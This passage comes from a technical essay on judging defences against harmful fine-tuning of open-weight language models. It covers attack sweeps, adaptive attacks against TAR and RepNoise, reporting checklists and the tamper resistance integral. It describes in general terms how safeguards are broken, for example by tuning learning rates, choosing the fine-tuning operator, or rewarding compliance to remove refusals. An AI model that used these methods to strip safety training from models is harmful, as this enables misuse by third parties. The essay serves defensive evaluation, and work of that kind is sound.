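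The new prompts must also be absent from the data used to train the defence and the attack. In the original RepNoise evaluation, Qi and colleagues found that 75.3% of the test items also appeared in that training data. Training either one on test items can make it look better than it is.

Choosing the best score from many trials inflates the control's result too, so using the same number of trials and prompts for both models cancels part of the bias. If a developer tries many versions of a defence and keeps the one with the lowest score, that score is biased low, so the final version needs to be tested with an attack that wasn't used to choose it.

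### Plotting the search

A worst-case score is more informative when the evaluator reports how much searching went into finding it. *Show Your Work* recommends plotting the expected best result against the number of trials. The paper compares ordinary models, but its method applies directly to attacks.

Suppose the evaluator runs N random trials and sorts their harmfulness scores from lowest, v₁, to highest, v_N. An attacker who made only n random attempts would expect a best score of about

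Σ vᵢ × [(i/N)ⁿ − ((i − 1)/N)ⁿ], summed over i from 1 to N.

The bracket is the probability that vᵢ is the highest of n scores drawn at random from the N, with repeats allowed. If a trial violates the utility constraint, it makes sense to give it the defended model's pre-attack score, since the attacker can discard the ruined model and go back to the original.

If four trials scored 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, the expected score of a single attempt is their average, about 0.38. For two attempts, the formula gives an expected best score of 0.52. The evaluator can draw the whole curve without extra runs.

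The shape of the curve helps show what a defence has achieved. If the defended model's curve levels off below the control's, the defence has probably lowered the most harm an attacker can reach within the ranges searched. If it rises more slowly to the same height, the defence has only made effective settings harder to find. For example, suppose 30% of random configurations break the control and 5% break the defended model. For a 95% chance of success, an attacker needs 9 attempts against the control and 59 against the defended model. That is substantially more work, but one determined attacker can do it once and share the result. A 40-trial sweep would miss the defended model's weakness 13% of the time.

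Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that the formula tends to give values that are too low, which makes attacks look weaker than they are when testing a defence. Their correction averages the highest score over every possible set of n different trials. In the example, averaging over the six possible pairs gives 0.57 instead of 0.52. The correction isn't always an improvement, though. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021) compared three estimators in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* and found that the two biased ones led to the fewest wrong conclusions about which of two models was better. They suggest that low variance may matter more than being unbiased.

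Either way, a curve estimated from a few dozen trials is uncertain. Lourie and colleagues drew two samples of 25 trials from the same search data on two text classifiers. In one sample, the first classifier eventually overtook the second, and in the other it never did. Resampling the trials, the usual way to estimate such uncertainty, doesn't work well here. When Tang and colleagues resampled 50 trials to estimate the best result out of 20, their 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 70% of the time.

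Lourie and colleagues derived confidence bands that hold at their stated level. To put an 80%-confidence upper limit on the best result of k attempts, an evaluator needs about 6.25 × k trials. A sweep of 40 trials can therefore limit an attacker's best result from about six random attempts at that confidence level, but not from 40.

These methods assume that every trial is an independent random draw. TamperBench's search program uses earlier results to choose later trials, which helps it find strong attacks but means the trials aren't independent. An evaluator with enough compute for both could use random search for the curve and an adaptive search like TamperBench's to look for a stronger worst-case attack.

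### Lessons from adversarial examples

Researchers met a similar problem with adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly so that a model gets them wrong, such as a photograph with a few altered pixels. Many defences looked strong when their developers tested them but failed when someone designed an attack specifically for them.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner called for adaptive attacks in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). An adaptive attacker knows exactly how the defence works and designs the attack after the defence is complete. If the developers then change the defence, they need to design a new attack. The paper compares the final attack to a test set, which a researcher should not use while still improving a model.

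In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen defences from leading conferences, even though the original evaluations had attempted adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have broken all thirteen. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks can't be automated and always need careful tuning to the particular defence.

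That may be slightly too strong, because automation helps when the program can adapt. A year later, *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) presented a program that searches for an attack suited to each defence. It matched or beat the best standard set of attacks against 24 defences, and for ten of them it found 3.0% to 50.8% more adversarial examples.

The same thing seems to be happening with fine-tuning defences. Hossain and colleagues cite a review in which Casper and others found that developers often report that their defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while in independent tests the best defences resist several hundred.

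A hyperparameter sweep is an automated attack that can only find settings within its ranges. The gentler attack on TAR came from studying the loss curve, not from a wider search. Evaluators should therefore inspect the loss and gradients of failed runs, consider how the defence might be causing the failure, and design at least one attack based on that explanation.

*Obfuscated Gradients* also recommends running many attacks and counting the most successful one for each image. An attacker who keeps several fine-tuned models could likewise put each question to all of them. If one model answers 60% of harmful requests and another answers 50%, the two together answer at least 60% and possibly all of them. The best single model's score can therefore understate the threat. This doesn't apply to multiple-choice tests of knowledge, because the attacker wouldn't know which model was right. Taking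 the highest score for each question also favours answers that the judge mistakenly scored too high, so an evaluator should check some of the top-scoring answers by hand.

### The cost of a full search

The obvious objection is that this tuning takes too much compute. Running 40 trials for each of two operators on each of two models takes 160 training runs. Repeating the three strongest attacks for each operator and model with five new seeds adds 60. Large models increase the compute needed for every run, and each new operator adds more runs. Even Hossain and colleagues didn't run a sweep for one attack, which changes the model's internal representation of the prompt, because each run took seven to eight times as much compute as fine-tuning.

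Most evaluations can end early. An evaluator can start with the attacks that need the least compute and stop once one succeeds and the result holds on new prompts. Only a defence that survives each of these attacks needs the full search, and judging by results so far, few would need it.

If the search is still too large to run, the developer can make a narrower claim. Qi and colleagues recommend that developers either test a defence with a thorough search of everything its threat model allows or narrow the threat model. A developer who can run only a LoRA sweep of up to 100 steps can claim resistance only to attacks within that sweep.

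This is a good reply to the complaint about cost. The narrower claim may be all that a fine-tuning service with the same limits needs, but someone deciding whether to publish a dangerous model's weights would still not know what happens beyond those limits.

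## What a report must contain to support a claim of protection

A report has to describe the search for a strong attack as well as its result, because readers can't judge a defence from its score alone. A harmfulness score of 0.2 after fine-tuning could come from hundreds of well-tuned attacks, or from a single attack with a learning rate too low to teach the model anything.

### The minimum contents

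Each item in this table prevents a particular mistake.

| What to report | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|
| Operators tested, with LoRA's rank, alpha and target modules | Assuming that a LoRA result covers full fine-tuning, or the reverse |
| Range searched for each setting, and whether the best value lay inside it | Trusting a search that stopped before the attack peaked |
| Number of trials for each operator and model | Mistaking a short search for a strong defence |
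| Number of seeds, with the score of every repeated run | Mistaking an attacker's bad luck for resistance |
| Steps, batch size and tokens | Comparing budgets in different units |
| The undefended control under the same sweep | Crediting the defence when the attack was weak |
| Utility before the defence, after it and after each attack | Mistaking a damaged model for a protected one |
| Worst case for each operator | Losing the one attack that works in an average |
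| Failed and diverged runs | Treating a breakdown in training as proof of resistance |

The same diverged run can count for a defence, against it or not at all, depending on the evaluation. Rosati and colleagues count diverged runs as successes for SpecDef. *TamperTest* penalises a defended model when an attack destroys its abilities. The utility constraint in TamperBench excludes diverged runs.

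A report should list these runs separately, with their learning rates, and give the matching results for the control. If 15 of 40 attacks diverge on both models, the learning rates were probably too high, and the evaluator ran only 25 useful trials. If the 15 diverge only on the defended model, the defence is the likely cause, and the evaluator should try a gentler start, which made full fine-tuning reliable against TAR.

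The exact version of the defended model matters too. Qi and colleagues tested two versions of TAR's biosecurity model. The earlier one revealed much of its supposedly removed knowledge when they put the questions in chat format. The later one did not, but it was oversensitive to harmless questions about biology. If a result is labelled only "TAR", readers can't tell which problem to expect.

Qi and colleagues also published a five-point checklist for evaluating defences. Three of the points also appear in the advice on tuning: repeat attacks with different seeds and report the worst result, use well-tested attack code, and either search everything the threat model allows or narrow the claim.

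They also recommend a broad set of ordinary safety and utility benchmarks, because a defence can do damage its developers weren't looking for. For example, TAR was built to remove hazardous knowledge, but the defended model answered some harmful requests the original model would have refused.

Qi and colleagues suggest that developers test a defence in two ways before calling it "unlearning": by changing the format of the prompt, and by fine-tuning the model on data unrelated to the removed subject. If either test brings the knowledge back, the defence only hid it, and the report should say so.

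The checklist should include an undefended control, which it omits even though Qi and colleagues attacked one alongside RepNoise. BECON's low scores under full fine-tuning are hard to interpret because nobody published results for the same attacks on an undefended model.

### Why averages mislead

In the first version of their paper, Tamirisa and colleagues reported TAR's average result against 28 attackers. For biosecurity, 20 fine-tuned on the same dataset with different settings, and the other eight used three other datasets. Only two attackers used LoRA, and both broke the defence.

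An invented case shows how much an average like this can hide. Suppose 26 attackers bring a model to 30% accuracy on hazardous questions and two bring it to 65%. The mean is

(26 × 30% + 2 × 65%) / 28 = 32.5%,

while the worst case is 65%. A reader who sees only the mean would think the knowledge was almost inaccessible, but anyone who picked one of the two successful attacks would have most of it.

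Unlike the worst case, the mean also falls when the evaluator adds weak attackers. Adding another 28 that reach 30% would lower it to about 31%, although the model would be just as easy to break.

A separate average for each operator is better. In the invented case, if the two successful attackers were the only ones using LoRA, the averages would be 30% for full fine-tuning and 65% for LoRA, which would make the problem obvious. But the gap is that clear only because both LoRA attacks succeeded. If an evaluator ran ten LoRA configurations, and nine reached 28% while one reached 66%, LoRA's average would be about 32%. The headline figure should therefore be the worst case for each operator, with the average beside it to show how typical that result is.

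Qi and colleagues point out that an evaluator has to account for clusters of similar tests, even when measuring accidental damage, where an average is informative. Twenty variations on one attack are not twenty independent samples of how people fine-tune models.

### Measuring the whole attack

A worst-case score measures how much harm an attacker can reach, but not how long that takes. The simplest measure of delay is steps to recovery, the number of training steps before harmfulness passes a chosen threshold. By this measure, TAR slowed attackers down even though they eventually succeeded.

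The number of steps to recovery depends on the threshold, the learning rate and the batch size. An attack that passes the threshold after 100 steps has processed 6,400 examples at a batch size of 64, but only 400 at a batch size of 4. Even a large number of steps may not be much of an obstacle. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, note that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. A report that gives steps to recovery should also state how long those steps take and how much they cost.

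TamperTest's tamper resistance integral uses the whole attack instead of one moment in it. At training step t, Safety(t) is the share of hazardous-biology questions that the model gets wrong, and Capability(t) is its average accuracy on three general benchmarks. For an attack of T steps, the integral is

TRI = ∫₀ᵀ Safety(t) × Capability(t) dt.

In practice, the evaluator measures both quantities every 100 steps and estimates the area under the curve. The published values all lie between 0.14 and 0.36, so the attack length must have been rescaled to 1.

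Multiplying safety by capability at each step means a model scores well only if it has both at the same time. A model that is safe but useless early in the attack and useful but unsafe later scores badly throughout. The integral also distinguishes a model that fails after 50 steps from one that fails after 400, which a test at the end of the attack would not.

But very different outcomes can produce the same integral. The table below shows safety multiplied by capability for three invented models during two parts of a 500-step attack.

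| Model | First 400 steps | Last 100 steps | Integral |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.66 × 0.60 | 0.66 × 0.60 | 0.396 |
| B | 0.75 × 0.60 | 0.30 × 0.60 | 0.396 |
| C | 0.99 × 0.40 | 0.99 × 0.40 | 0.396 |

Model A resists the attack well, since it never gets more than 34% of the hazardous questions right. Model B resists until step 400 and then fails completely, leaving the attacker with a capable model that gets 70% right. Model C has less general ability than the other two and gets almost all the hazardous questions wrong. An attacker who can run all 500 steps would choose Model B, but the integral does not distinguish between the models.

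Model C also shows a problem with the definition of safety. Guessing on four-option questions gives a safety score of 0.75, so a model can score higher only by doing worse than chance. In the TamperTest experiments, the TAR model's safety averaged 0.917 over the attacks, which implies an accuracy of about 8%. It probably failed to give valid answers to many questions. Its capability averaged only 0.144, and it came last of the eleven models.

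A model's integral can also be high for reasons unrelated to a defence. Phi-3-Mini, an ordinary small model from Microsoft, had the highest score, 0.358. A model can score well because it has little knowledge of hazardous biology compared with other subjects.

The best of the three defended Llama models used latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal states during safety training. It scored 0.321, compared with 0.316 for an undefended Llama model. That difference is very weak evidence that the defence helped, because changing the batch size moved the undefended model's score by 0.022, more than four times as much. The two models also had different base versions, since the undefended model was Llama 3.1 and the defended one was based on Llama 3.

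TamperTest found similar rankings across four kinds of attack data and concludes that the integral reflects the models, not the attack settings. That seems premature, because all the attacks used full fine-tuning for 500 steps at a single learning rate, 0.00002. Changing the operator and the learning rate has reversed conclusions about several defences. The published integral also averages over both attacks and time.

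The integral would be more useful as a supplement to a tuned sweep. An evaluator could calculate it for the strongest attack with each operator and publish the safety and capability curves so readers can see when and why the score fell.

### How to word the claim

The TL-15 rating for safes is a good precedent because it specifies an expert attacker, common burglary tools and a time limit of 15 minutes. A fine-tuning claim can specify the same things, with an evaluator who tunes each attack to the defence as the expert, the data and operators as the tools, and the number of training steps and trials as the time limit.

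A burglar usually has to open a safe before someone interrupts, so a delay of 15 minutes may save its contents. But someone who has downloaded a model can attack it for months without anyone noticing, and can share the result once an attack works. A limit on training steps is therefore meaningful only if there is good reason to think that attackers can't exceed it, as with a fine-tuning service that sets the limit itself.

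The narrowest useful claim covers one operator within a stated budget. With invented numbers, it might read:

> "In 40 LoRA attacks of up to 500 steps, with learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.001, the highest harmfulness score was 0.22. In the same search on the undefended model, the highest score was 0.81. Both figures exclude attacks that reduced the model's utility by more than 10%."

To support this claim, a developer needs to run one LoRA sweep on each model, find a best learning rate inside the swept range, and repeat the strongest attacks with new seeds and prompts. The claim would be useful to a provider that trains customers' models only with LoRA and stays within those limits. It would be of little use for open-weight models.

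A stronger claim covers several operators, each tuned separately:

> "We attacked the model with LoRA, with full fine-tuning and by training only its upper layers, using 40 trials of up to 1,000 steps for each method. Full fine-tuning produced the highest harmfulness score, 0.31. The undefended model reached 0.84. We excluded attacks that removed more than 10% of the model's utility."

To support a claim of protection, a report must include a separate range of learning rates and a control for each fine-tuning operator, and at least one attack designed around the way the defence works. These tests don't show what happens with more steps or better data, but they avoid the mistake of testing only the operator that the defence was built to resist.

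The most general claim is also the shortest:

> "The model resists harmful fine-tuning."

Taken literally, this claim covers every operator, dataset and budget, so no finite set of tests can establish it, and it is probably false for any model. According to Casper and colleagues, enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can at best make the attack sufficiently difficult. A developer could defend a claim that an attack would need a stated amount of specialised data and computing. The evidence would still have to include repeated failures by skilled outsiders who were free to choose their own methods, and few defences have come close to that.

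No fine-tuning result, however thorough, says anything about attacks that need no training, to which *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) found some safeguards still vulnerable.

### Published claims and outside tests

Defences usually look stronger in their developers' tests than in anyone else's. Casper and colleagues note that developers report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, while the best defences last several hundred training steps in outside tests. Defences that last longer tend to reduce the model's general knowledge and fluency considerably.

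These two figures are in different units, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. At 64 examples per step, 300 steps use 19,200 examples, which is already in the tens of thousands, but at 4 examples per step they use only 1,200. A report therefore needs to give the batch size and the number of tokens as well as the number of steps.

For some defences, though, the gap is clearly real. Tamirisa and colleagues claimed that TAR resisted attacks of up to 5,000 steps, but Qi and colleagues broke it within 1,000, and Rosati and colleagues needed 126 or fewer at most learning rates. RepNoise's developers reported that it withstood 10,000 harmful examples, or 2,500 steps at their batch size of 4. Qi and colleagues broke it just by reordering the same examples.

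These tests were possible because both defences' developers, to their credit, stated what the defences were meant to resist and released their models and code. If a report includes neither the weights nor the code, nobody else can repeat its search for attacks, and readers have to take the result on trust. Such a report should at least state who ran the attacks and whether they also built the defence.

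### What developers report at release

Few developers of advanced open-weight models publish results from fine-tuning attacks. When Casper and colleagues surveyed the field, they knew of only one such model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported attacking it this way before release.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's assumed attacker as a technically skilled group that could collect specialised data and spend at least a million dollars on computing. The group could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, but it could train gpt-oss much further.

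Wallace and colleagues attacked the model mainly with reinforcement learning, using the software that OpenAI uses to train its own reasoning models. They first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, which brought refusals close to zero while preserving its other abilities. They then trained it to do as well as possible on biology tasks using a web browser and on cybersecurity exercises using a computer terminal.

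Wallace and colleagues assumed that an attacker could remove the refusals from gpt-oss and measured how dangerous the model would then be, rather than evaluating a defence. On the four main biology tests, the attacked model scored slightly higher than OpenAI's o3 on one and lower on the others. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its threshold for high risk, and these results contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss.

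In both kinds of evaluation, an attack that is too weak makes the model look safer than it is. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that more data, better tools or further training, for example on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data, might have produced a more capable model. They tried supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers, only for cybersecurity. Neither it nor any other alternative improved results there by more than four percentage points. Their attacker had a large budget but a fairly narrow set of methods.

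They also compared the attacked gpt-oss model with other developers' open models, which they had not fine-tuned in the same way. This probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison, so it does not weaken their conclusion that the release added little risk.

At least one other company reported similar tests in 2026. Thinking Machines, whose LoRA research shows how strongly results depend on the learning rate, released two open-weight models that July, Inkling and Inkling-Small. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes fine-tuning versions of both to comply with harmful requests. These versions gave no new help with weapons or cyberattacks and remained comparable to existing open models.

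This is useful but hard to evaluate, because the company does not give the operator, learning rate, number of steps or number of seeds. It describes training the models to stop refusing but, unlike OpenAI, does not describe training them to become better at dangerous tasks. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) and *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) mention versions with refusals suppressed but contain no scores for them.

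The cards list StrongREJECT results of 98.6% and 98.4%, apparently on a scale where higher means safer. These scores are for the models as released, before any fine-tuning, so they are not evidence of protection against it. Thinking Machines itself warns that refusals are not a durable safeguard once the weights are public.

Developers have a legitimate reason to withhold some details. Wallace and colleagues described their method only at a high level to avoid helping attackers. But most of the minimum contents would be of little use to an attacker. A developer can publish the operators, the number of trials, the control's results and the worst case for each operator without revealing the training data or the most damaging configuration.

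An outside auditor could check the rest in private. The British government's AI Security Institute recommends audits with full access to open-weight models, because testing only their inputs and outputs can't reveal what someone could do by modifying them. An auditor with that access could rerun the strongest attacks, try others the developer had not considered, and publish the worst result without the settings that produced it.
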